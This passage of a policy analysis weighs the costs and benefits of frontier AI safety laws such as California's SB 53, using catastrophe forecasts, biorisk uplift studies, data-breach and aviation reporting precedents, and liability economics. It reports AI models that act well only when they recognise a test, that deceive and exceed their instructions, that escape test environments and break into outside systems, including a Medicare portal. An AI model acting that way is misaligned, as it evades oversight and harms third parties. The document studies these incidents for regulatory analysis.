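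The large percentages appear to contain an error. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP, but by Jones's calculation, people would pay only 0.6 of a year's GDP to eliminate all of the removable risk. The model seems to compare the cost of one year's spending with the safety gained from ten years' spending. If the cost covers all ten years, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero, and it stays at zero until the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The simpler 1.8% result needs the same correction, because it is a share of one year's GDP. Spread over ten years, it is 0.18% a year, or about $50 billion annually for the US.

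Even after that correction, the result doesn't apply directly to a law. Jones assumes that spending a year's US GDP, about $29 trillion, would cut the risk by 0.25 percentage points, without specifying what the money would buy. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion would cut a broader set of risks by 0.1 percentage points, which makes each dollar nearly 30 times as effective. Neither assumption is based on measurements. A law might also do much better or worse than either, since its effect depends on what it makes developers do and hardly at all on how much they spend.

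### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

In its June 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI progresses.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

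These forecasts imply a yearly chance of about 0.018% with slow progress and 0.22% with rapid progress, when spread over the four and a half years from the survey to the end of 2030. If the catastrophe killed 10% of Americans, 34 million people would die, a loss valued at $483 trillion. The expected yearly loss to Americans is therefore about $86 billion with slow progress and $1.1 trillion with rapid progress. Both figures use the smallest death toll that meets the definition.

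Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a disaster killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a law passed now deserves less credit for preventing the largest catastrophes, because a similar law would have followed anyway. It would still deserve credit for preventing the smaller disaster that would have come first.

### AI-enabled epidemics

An engineered epidemic is easier to analyse than a loss of control because researchers can study the steps involved and test whether AI helps with them. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics, accidental or deliberate, that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance of one in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top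 team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

AI had already met that condition. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top-performing virologists on the test in April 2025. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, the median expert's forecast should therefore now be 1.5%.

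Later evidence suggests the test score was a poor guide to the danger. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. All could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters turned off. The three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells and got further through most procedures. The researchers estimated from all the tasks combined that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

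Knowing the answers and using them in a laboratory are different skills. The novices often struggled to get accurate answers from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Novices did much better in a study of computer-based tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Those using AI beat expert baselines on several tests, though the AI models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

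Forecasters found the laboratory result mildly reassuring. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before and after they learned the result. Their median forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The earlier panel had predicted 1.5% if AI passed the virology test, but the median in this survey started at 0.3% even though AI had already passed.

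The trial used models from mid-2025, and today's models are far more capable, so it cannot show that the current risk is low. It also tested only novices. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that experts still debate whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have relevant skills. Parry and colleagues report that the median forecast of an outbreak would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found a stronger result, with 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without it.

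Safeguards also lower the forecasts substantially. Williams and colleagues asked experts to estimate the yearly risk of an epidemic if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median estimate was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. A frontier AI law could account for only part of that drop, because the screening requirement applies to a different industry.

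### What the added epidemic risk costs

To estimate the monetary cost of the added risk, an analyst needs the average number of deaths per epidemic. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses 2.5 million, based mainly on natural epidemics. The average depends heavily on rare, extremely deadly epidemics. Most of the estimates he compares are between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but they fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

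Righetti also estimates the probability that an individual or a very small group will start an epidemic. His model multiplies the number of people with the skill to make a virus by the share who would try in a given year and the chance that an attack would start an epidemic. He considers AI that enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza virus and helps attackers with planning. Without further safeguards, such AI would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%. He estimates that this would cause 12,000 additional deaths a year, a loss of about $100 billion at $8.75 million per life.

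That figure is probably too low for a cost-benefit test, even on Righetti's assumptions. Multiplying the added risk of 0.9 percentage points by 2.5 million deaths gives 22,500 deaths a year. His headline figures appear to be medians from simulations, but a cost-benefit test needs the mean, which accounts for the small chance of a very deadly epidemic. His 90% interval for total yearly deaths with such AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000.

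For each of four estimates of the added risk, the table uses 2.5 million deaths and a value of $14.2 million per life. The last column assumes that one in 24 of the dead is American.

| Estimate | Added yearly risk | Added deaths a year, worldwide | Value worldwide | Value for Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues: AI matches top virologists on the test | 1.2 points | 30,000 | $426 billion | $18 billion |
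| Righetti: AI helps lone attackers | 0.9 points | 22,500 | $320 billion | $13 billion |
| Reviewers of Righetti's model, same scenario | 0.5 points | 12,500 | $178 billion | $7 billion |
| Parry and colleagues: future trial finds a fivefold gain | 0.4 points | 10,000 | $142 billion | $6 billion |

The true American share may be somewhat higher. Covid-19 killed roughly 20 million people worldwide, of whom about 1.3 million, or one in 15, were Americans. The table also leaves out illness, lost schooling and economic damage.

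The figure in each row depends on AI meeting a condition. AI has met the first row's condition, though the later survey suggests experts now think this raises the risk less than they previously thought. The laboratory trial found no sign that mid-2025 models met the other conditions, so an official should multiply the figures in those rows by the chance that current or forthcoming models meet them.

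### How much weight can the forecasts bear?

Experts who have studied the same evidence disagree about AI risk by a factor of more than 100. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a project in which people worried about AI and sceptics spent weeks discussing their differences. The worried group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Discussion narrowed the gap by only about one percentage point.

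The groups' long-run forecasts were much closer. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance and the worried group a 40% chance that AI would severely harm humanity, including by causing extinction, large falls in population or widespread misery. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, which is what matters to a test that covers the next ten years.

Forecasts of engineered pandemics show a similar pattern. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, biosecurity experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.8%. For extinction, their estimates were 1% and 0.01%.

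Forecasters' track record doesn't settle who is right, because they have erred in both directions. They expected AI to take years longer than it did to pass the virology test, but they overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. The median forecast in Parry and colleagues' survey was that 27% of novices with AI would succeed, about five times the true figure. Superforecasters came closest, with a median of 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 40%. This is a reason to give extra weight to superforecasters, who have often given lower estimates of catastrophic risk, but it is only one trial.

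Shulman and Thornley reply that a case for precautions often requires only that the risk exceed some low value. Suppose the sceptics are right about the 0.12%, and only a hundredth of that risk falls within the next ten years. The yearly chance is then about one in 830,000. If the catastrophe killed every American, the expected loss would still be $5.8 billion a year.

Disagreement also raises the expected loss above what sceptics believe. An official who gives the sceptics a 90% chance of being right and the worried group 10% should use an average of about 2.1%, nearly 20 times the sceptics' estimate. Averaging also lets anyone raise the result by naming an enormous number. Officials can limit this problem by giving little weight to people with poor forecasting records, but they can't remove it, because nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction.

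### Is the price of a life valid when everyone might die?

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, often around 1 in 10,000, so using it for a disaster that kills billions may seem absurd.

But a safety law changes each person's risk by a small amount, and the test puts a price on that change. In Shulman and Thornley's example, each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 percentage points over ten years, or about 1 in 18,000 a year, which is well within the usual range. The price becomes doubtful only for large changes in risk. Jones calculates that at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head and more than many people could pay.

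Likewise, an analyst can use the expected yearly loss of $1.1 trillion in the rapid scenario to value a law that removes a thousandth of the risk, but not one that removes most of it, because the figure isn't the sum that Americans would pay to eliminate the risk altogether.

Another difficulty is that workers who accept a small risk for higher pay expect their families and society to survive them. Shulman and Thornley think the usual value placed on preventing a death may be too low for catastrophes, because these deaths would be especially unpleasant. They point out that US and British agencies have recommended a higher value for preventing deaths from cancer than for preventing accidental ones. On the other hand, people want a longer life partly for things that depend on a functioning economy, so a precaution that saved their lives but left society in ruins would be worth less to them.

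### Unlimited losses and competing disasters

The economist Martin Weitzman pointed out in a 2009 paper on climate change that the expected loss from a disaster can have no upper limit if its probability falls more slowly than its size grows. For example, if each tenfold increase in size only halves the probability, each step adds five times as much expected loss as the one before, and the total grows without end. Under Weitzman's assumptions, society should be willing to give up almost everything today to avoid the worst outcomes, which makes cost-benefit analysis useless.

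Counting only people now alive limits the possible loss. No disaster can kill more than 340 million Americans, and regulators put a finite price on each death, so the loss can't exceed $4.8 quadrillion. Weitzman's warning still matters below that limit, because the largest events dominate the total and have the least evidence behind them. Righetti's averages, for example, fall by more than half when he leaves out the deadliest epidemics.

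Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that governments can't judge large precautions against different catastrophes one at a time. Suppose society faces six possible disasters, and avoiding any one of them would be worth a fifth of its consumption. A project to prevent any one disaster might pass a cost-benefit test alone, but paying a fifth of consumption for each would cost 120% of what society consumes. Paying for the first few projects makes people poorer, so further sacrifices hurt more. In a later paper, Martin and Pindyck included deaths, using the value of a statistical life, and found that avoiding major pandemics could be worth 10% or more of yearly consumption.

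This objection is serious for a programme that costs several percent of GDP, but it has little force against duties that cost $64 million a year, because people would hardly notice the effect on their consumption. Precautions can also overlap in what they prevent. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. If a monitoring system had already halved the second chance, the same research rules would cut it by only 0.25 points. An AI law is likewise worth less if DNA screening already stops most attackers, so an analyst should subtract that overlap from the law's benefits.

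### Expected losses in the wide test

The table below shows yearly losses to Americans, based on the author's synthesis of these forecasts. The wide test adds these losses to the narrow test's totals of $28 million, $740 million and $15 billion.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled epidemics | $0 | $6 billion | $18 billion |
| AI catastrophe | $6 billion | $86 billion | $1.1 trillion |
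| Share within the laws' reach | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| **Added loss within reach** | **$0.6 billion** | **$28 billion** | **$650 billion** |

The low case assumes AI adds nothing to the risk of epidemics and uses the sceptics' forecast, with a hundredth of the risk in the next ten years. The middle case uses the outbreak forecast for a fivefold gain in the laboratory and the slow scenario for catastrophe. The high case uses the 1.5% epidemic forecast and the rapid scenario. The first two rows double count some risk, because an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would belong in both.

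The shares of the risk that the laws could affect are guesses, the same ones used for single large events in the narrow test. They are well below 100% because the laws can't control a foreign military's model or an open-weight model already in circulation.

In every case, most of the added loss comes from the catastrophe row, which has the least evidence behind it. Some officials may accept forecasts of epidemics but refuse to put a number on the death of a tenth of humanity. For them, the added loss within reach would be about $1.8 billion a year in the middle case, still more than twice the narrow test's total.

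## How much testing and incident reporting reduce harm

A law will prevent only part of the losses within its reach. The share it prevents, its effectiveness (e), is the least measured number in the calculation, but an analyst can break it into steps and look for evidence on each.

A safety test prevents harm only if it finds the danger, the finding changes what the developer does, and the change stops harm that no other model would have caused. An incident report prevents harm only if it arrives, an official understands it, and someone acts on it. If each of three steps independently succeeds half the time, all three succeed only one time in eight. The law also deserves credit only for tests and reports that would not have happened without it.

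### Whether tests find the danger

Tests of what a model can do are more reliable than tests of what it will do. A model that writes a working exploit in a test has the skill, but a model that fails may still have it, because it may have held back or the testers may have used the wrong prompts. OpenAI's tests of its Astra model left this doubt in August 2026. The company said it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

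Another problem with tests of behaviour, often called alignment tests, is that a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. The UK AI Security Institute reports possible signs of this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), its study of a cyber test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said that they were in a test. They may be safer or just better at recognising tests.

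Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models while wrongly flagging 5% of safe ones. A model that passes has about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave safely during it, the test catches only 45% of them, and a model that passes has about a 6% chance of being dangerous. The test is still useful because it lowers the chance from 10% to 6%, but anyone relying on the 1.2% figure will underestimate the risk by a factor of about five.

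METR had similar doubts about an entire safety assessment. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developer's intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, not because of safeguards or training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Testing doesn't prevent harm if it would find a low risk even when the risk is high, and limited capability will protect people less with each new model.

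### Whether a finding changes a decision

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of test results stopping a release. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026 but cancelled the launch in late September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. Seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the next version.

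The tests found a problem and the company acted on it, but this is weak evidence of what a law would add. OpenAI seems to have made the decision by itself. Jasper Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the outcome but thinks a private company shouldn't be the one to decide. It's also unclear how much harm GPT-6.1 would have done.

SB 53 could matter more when a developer is tempted to skip a promised test because a rival is about to launch. OpenAI now runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model before OpenAI's staff use it. If a developer promises such an evaluation in its published framework and then skips it, California's attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with the revenue from a new model, so most of the deterrent would have to come from bad publicity.

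Competition makes such cases likely. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its security and delayed a larger training run until 28 August. Days before OpenAI announced these precautions, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough and that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public. A common legal standard would protect cautious developers from falling behind less cautious ones, but California's law doesn't yet set one because each developer writes its own framework.

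### Whether another model does the same harm

Critics of frontier laws argue that open-weight models cancel the benefit of withholding a dangerous model, because criminals can get the same help elsewhere. How much of the benefit is lost depends on how long the ability stays dangerous. Suppose criminals would exploit a new ability at a steady rate, and an open-weight model catches up six months after a developer withholds or restricts its own. If the ability stays dangerous for ten years, the restriction prevents 5% of the harm. If defenders fix the relevant weaknesses after one year, it prevents half. A restriction therefore prevents a larger share of the harm from hacking techniques that defenders can block than from knowledge that stays dangerous, such as how to make a biological virus.

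The objection is much weaker for accidents. When a developer's own agents break out of a test and attack another company, they aren't doing something that a criminal with an open-weight model would otherwise have done. Better containment at OpenAI would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in no matter how many open-weight models existed. But the laws will cover a smaller share of such accidents if developers outside their reach start running equally capable agents.

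### Whether reports arrive and lead to action

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A report in June would have let officials look for the same weakness in other systems three months sooner.

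A reporting duty seems the obvious remedy, but California's would probably not have helped. SB 53 covers four kinds of incident:

- access to or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

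A minor data breach fits none of these unless the agent also deceived OpenAI. The 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so it never starts if the developer doesn't detect the breach. The report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no duty to warn Australia.

SB 53's reporting channel has been open since January 2026, but the law doesn't require an anonymised summary of the reports until 2027, so there is no official count to judge it by. Public evidence suggests that the law's definition of an incident is too narrow. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. It recommends wider incident reporting and mandatory independent testing.

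Some incidents will stay hidden even under a wider definition. Bisogni, Asghari and Van Eeten note that an unknown number of data breaches remained hidden a decade after many US states had required companies to disclose them. Employees can report some of these incidents, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of workers it protects.

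Officials also need the power to act on the reports they receive. California can't currently order a developer to shut down a dangerous model, though the November recommendations would let it do so in an emergency. For now, a report mostly helps officials warn others and decide whether to investigate.

Developers learn from their own incidents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face break-in as one of two reasons for the company's stronger safeguards. OpenAI didn't need a regulator to tell it about that break-in. A reporting duty adds a benefit when it helps other developers avoid the same mistake.

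### What older reporting rules achieved

Data-breach notification laws are the best-measured precedent. California's took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every US state had one. Because the states acted at different times, researchers can compare identity theft in states with and without a law. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) did this for 2002 to 2009 in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* and found that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1% on average. In a working-paper version, they estimated a 5.7% reduction (95% interval 1.7% to 9.8%), worth about $87 million a year.

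The laws may have reduced identity theft from breaches by more than those percentages suggest, because the data covered all reported identity theft, including cases that began with a stolen wallet. If breaches caused 35% of cases, the top of the range the study cites, and the laws affected only those cases, a 6.1% fall in the total means a 17% fall in identity theft from breaches.

That effect would be surprisingly large for laws that work mainly by notifying people of breaches. The working paper cites a survey in which 44% of identity-theft victims had ignored breach notices. After one large breach, fewer than 10% of 163,000 people took up free credit monitoring. Stricter laws also did no better than lenient ones.

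Other results are weaker. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* describes an earlier version of the study, with data up to 2007, that found a reduction of only 2%. George Mason University's *George Mason research reveals massive failures in U.S. cybersecurity laws* (2024) reports that research covering 2005 to 2019 found no fall in breaches or in later misuse of the data. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether these laws work "far from settled".

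*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) may explain some of the disagreement, because it estimates each provision's effect separately. It compares each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states that hadn't.

| Provision | Change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Company must notify affected people | 3–5% fall |
| Company must also notify a state regulator | About 10% fall |
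| Company must send notices even when it judges the risk low | About 5% rise |

The 10% figure is the closest comparison for AI incident reports, which also go to a public authority. But identity theft is a common crime that follows familiar patterns, and state regulators can investigate breaches and recover money for victims. Officials who receive AI reports will see few cases, and the disasters that matter most may have no precedent.

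The rise in the last row is a reason for caution as California considers wider reporting, because officials could overlook an important report among hundreds of trivial ones. The comparison is loose, though, since the rise may have come from consumers tiring of notices or from notices prompting more victims to complain.

Aviation is a better guide to learning from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report errors to it in confidence, and the aviation regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations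 that they report promptly.

The number of accidents the system has prevented is hard to estimate. It started in every state at once, so researchers can't compare states with and without it, as they did for data-breach laws. It also started at about the time airlines were installing alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

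The aviation analogy works best for faults that recur. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all had models escape from test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), so a prompt account of one escape could help the other two companies. The analogy works less well for deliberate attacks, because criminals change their methods, while aviation hazards such as mountains are fixed. AI developers also have less reason than pilots to be candid, because SB 53 offers them no comparable waiver. Their lawyers will therefore tend to read the definition of a reportable incident narrowly.

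### What the information is worth

A report that prevents no harm by itself can still be worth its cost if it leads to better rules later. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law with this purpose. Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait, so the law aims to produce evidence for later decisions.

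The value of information is how much better the expected result of a decision is with the information than without it. For example, a regulator might be considering a rule on how developers contain AI agents during tests. The rule would cost $100 million a year, and the regulator doesn't know whether escapes are a serious problem.

| | Escapes are serious | Escapes are minor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20% | 80% |
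| Harm the rule would prevent each year | $300 million | $20 million |
| Net benefit of the rule | $200 million | −$80 million |

Without more evidence, the rule's expected benefit is $76 million a year, less than its cost, so the regulator should reject it. If the regulator could tell for certain from incident reports which column was true, it would adopt the rule only when escapes were serious. The reports would then be worth 20% × $200 million, or $40 million a year.

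Real reports are less reliable. Suppose they point to a serious problem 70% of the time when there is one, and 10% of the time when there isn't. A regulator who follows them has a 14% chance of gaining $200 million and an 8% chance of losing $80 million, for an average gain of $21.6 million a year. This is more than three times the middle estimate of the cost of incident reporting, $6 million a year.

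But the information has value only if someone uses it. If legislators respond to the evidence one time in four, the average gain falls to $5.4 million, slightly less than the cost of reporting. The gain is smaller still if the evidence would have become public anyway, and much of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents came from developers, evaluators and the press.

People who oppose regulation should also want this information. If the containment rule cost only $50 million a year, its expected benefit would exceed its cost, and the regulator should adopt it even without further evidence. Knowing for certain how serious escapes are would then be worth $24 million a year, because companies would avoid the rule's cost if escapes turned out to be minor.

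### Whether weak rules can backfire

A weak rule might do more harm than no rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this could happen in a model with two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist adapts it for a use such as medicine. The regulator first sets minimum safety levels for one or both companies. The developer then invests in safety, the specialist adds more, and they share the revenue.

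In the simplest version, safety is a single number. Suppose each company earns 2 for every unit of safety in the final product, and adding x units costs a company x². Without regulation, each company adds one unit, because additional safety would cost it more than it would earn. The product reaches a safety level of 2, and each company makes a profit of 4 − 1 = 3.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to bring the product's safety up to at least 1.8. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must make up the difference. The developer's profit rises to 3.6, and the specialist's falls to 3.6 − 3.24 = 0.36, which is still better than leaving the market. The rule has reduced the product's safety from 2 to 1.8, though a minimum of 2.2 would have increased it.

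Frontier AI laws regulate the general-purpose developer, so this result doesn't count against them. If the regulator in the example required the developer to supply 1.2 units and left the specialist alone, the specialist would still add one unit, bringing the product to 2.2. In a more detailed example, Laufer and colleagues also find that regulating the developer alone slightly improves safety and regulating both companies works better.

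The model assumes that the regulator can measure safety and strictly punish violations, and this simple version also assumes that safer products earn more. Neither assumption fits frontier AI well, because METR's review shows how hard it is to measure safety, and customers have little reason to pay extra to protect strangers from a catastrophe. Weak rules could still backfire in other ways. A developer might cut its own testing once it has an official auditor, or write a vaguer framework so that the attorney general has fewer promises to enforce.

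### Whether disclosure becomes a formality

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. The company still manages the most serious risks through its older Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI therefore seems to have complied more by describing its existing practices than by changing them.

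Moses (2026) argues in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that developers' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information. METR's review supports part of this complaint. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Disclosure tends to work when readers can easily act on it. Romanosky and colleagues cite Jin and Leslie's finding that publishing restaurants' hygiene results raised inspection scores and reduced food poisoning. Diners can choose another restaurant, but few people will read a safety framework before opening a chatbot. The documents could still help a few experts, such as evaluators, insurers and government lawyers. METR could challenge Anthropic's reasoning in detail because Anthropic had written it down.

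Audits are less likely to become a formality if the auditor doesn't depend on the company for work. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit than auditors hired by the factories, and the factories they audited polluted less. The risk from an AI model is much harder to measure than factory smoke, but an auditor who depends on an AI company for work has the same conflict of interest.

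### A range for each duty

In this table, the author synthesises the evidence and multiplies the steps to estimate the share of reachable loss that each duty prevents. The last column gives low, middle and high percentages, in that order, which are judgements informed by this evidence.

| Duty | Low | Middle | High | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 0% | 1% | 17% | Tests find 20%, 50% or 70% of dangers; a finding changes the decision in 25%, 50% or 80% of cases; no other model does the harm in 20%, 40% or 60%; the law causes 0%, 10% or 50% of the testing |
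| Yearly outside audit | 0.05% | 1.7% | 16% | Auditors find 5%, 20% or 30% of dangers that the developer missed or ignored; the developer fixes 50%, 70% or 90% of them; no other model does the harm in 20%, 40% or 60% of cases; the law causes 10%, 30% or 100% of the auditing |
| Incident reporting | 0.1% | 1.6% | 11% | A reportable warning comes before 10%, 40% or 60% of the harm; the report arrives and tells officials something new in 20%, 40% or 60% of cases; someone acts on it and prevents the harm in 5%, 10% or 30% |

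The benefit estimates assume that the law causes the same shares of testing and auditing as in the cost estimates, so costs and benefits have the same baseline. The ranges leave out the value of information for later rules. They shouldn't be added, because a test, an audit and an incident report may all catch the same fault. If the three duties worked independently, they would prevent about 38% of the reachable loss in the high case, not the 44% that adding them gives.

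The high value for incident reporting is close to Kesari's 10% for notifying state regulators. The middle value is much lower because California's definition of an incident misses cases like the Medicare breach, and state officials can do little in response to reports. Broader reporting and giving officials the power to shut models down would move the middle value towards the high one, if officials could keep up with the reports.

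The middle value for evaluation is low mainly because leading developers already test their models. If competition led them to drop half of that testing unless a law required it, the evaluation duty would prevent 5% of the reachable loss instead of 1%. The duty would also cost more, because the law would then account for half of the testing costs instead of a tenth.

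## What liability adds

Unlike the other duties, a liability rule leaves the choice of precautions to the developer. Damages move money from a company to its victims, so they are a transfer in a cost-benefit test. The benefit is the harm developers prevent because they expect to pay for it. The costs are the work of lawyers and courts, insurers' overheads, and the useful models developers hold back out of excessive caution.

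### How the threat of damages changes precautions

Suppose a model has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm to outsiders, an expected loss of $20 million, and a monitoring system that costs $6 million a year would halve that chance. A developer that never pays damages has little reason to buy the system, except to protect its reputation. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would buy the system, because that would save it $10 million a year in expected damages. It would not then buy a second system that costs $8 million and prevents another $3 million of expected harm, and society is better off without that system too. Full liability therefore leads a developer to take every precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents, and no others, without an official having to do the calculation.

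The monitoring system brings a net gain of $4 million a year before legal costs. If lawyers, courts and insurers take 30 cents for every dollar of damages, handling the remaining $10 million of expected damages costs $3 million, and the net gain falls to $1 million. Most of those legal costs arise only when something goes wrong, whereas auditors charge fees every year.

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it took reasonable care, whereas under negligence it pays only if it didn't. A negligence rule would also lead the developer to buy the monitoring system if it expected a court to treat going without it as careless, but under strict liability the court doesn't have to decide that.

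### When the harm is larger than the company

The main weakness of liability is that it can't make people pay more than they have. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) pointed out that someone with $30,000 therefore treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage exactly like one that does $30,000. AI developers are far richer, but the harm they might cause is larger too.

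Suppose a developer worth $800 billion has a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm. A precaution that costs $600 million a year would halve that chance.

| | Society | Developer under strict liability | Developer under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss without the precaution | $5 billion | $800 million | $800 million |
| Expected yearly loss with it | $2.5 billion | $400 million | $0 |
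| Saving from the precaution | $2.5 billion | $400 million | $800 million |
| Worth $600 million? | Yes | No | Yes |

Under strict liability, the developer bears only 16% of the expected harm and rejects a precaution worth four times its cost. A negligence rule works better here because a careful developer escapes liability. But that advantage depends on courts recognising proper care, and it disappears if the precaution costs more than $800 million. The developer's expected payment would probably also be smaller than the table assumes, because a company's market value isn't cash and its share price would collapse after a disaster.

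Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes two related problems. Under strict liability, a company worth less than $1 trillion has no financial reason to choose a release that might do $1 trillion of damage over a more profitable one that is equally likely to do $5 trillion. A company that has already caused ruinous harm may also take bigger risks while it waits for the verdict, hoping to earn enough to survive.

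### Harm that victims can't sue over

Even a developer that can afford the damages may never have to pay them. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital must show that the model made a difference and that the law holds the developer responsible for its customer's crime. Surnow calls the question of responsibility unsettled, and notes that American gun makers are generally immune from suits over gun deaths unless they knowingly broke the rules on sales. If victims could prove their case one time in four, the developer would expect to pay for only a quarter of the harm.

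When an AI agent causes harm without human direction, no criminal's act comes between the developer's conduct and the harm, but the victim may still get no compensation. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it, forcing the company to spend heavily on investigation and protection. He thinks tort law, which covers negligence and other civil wrongs, currently offers no compensation for this spending. The costs of the Hugging Face break-in, which were probably mostly for investigation and repairs, may be unrecoverable for the same reason.

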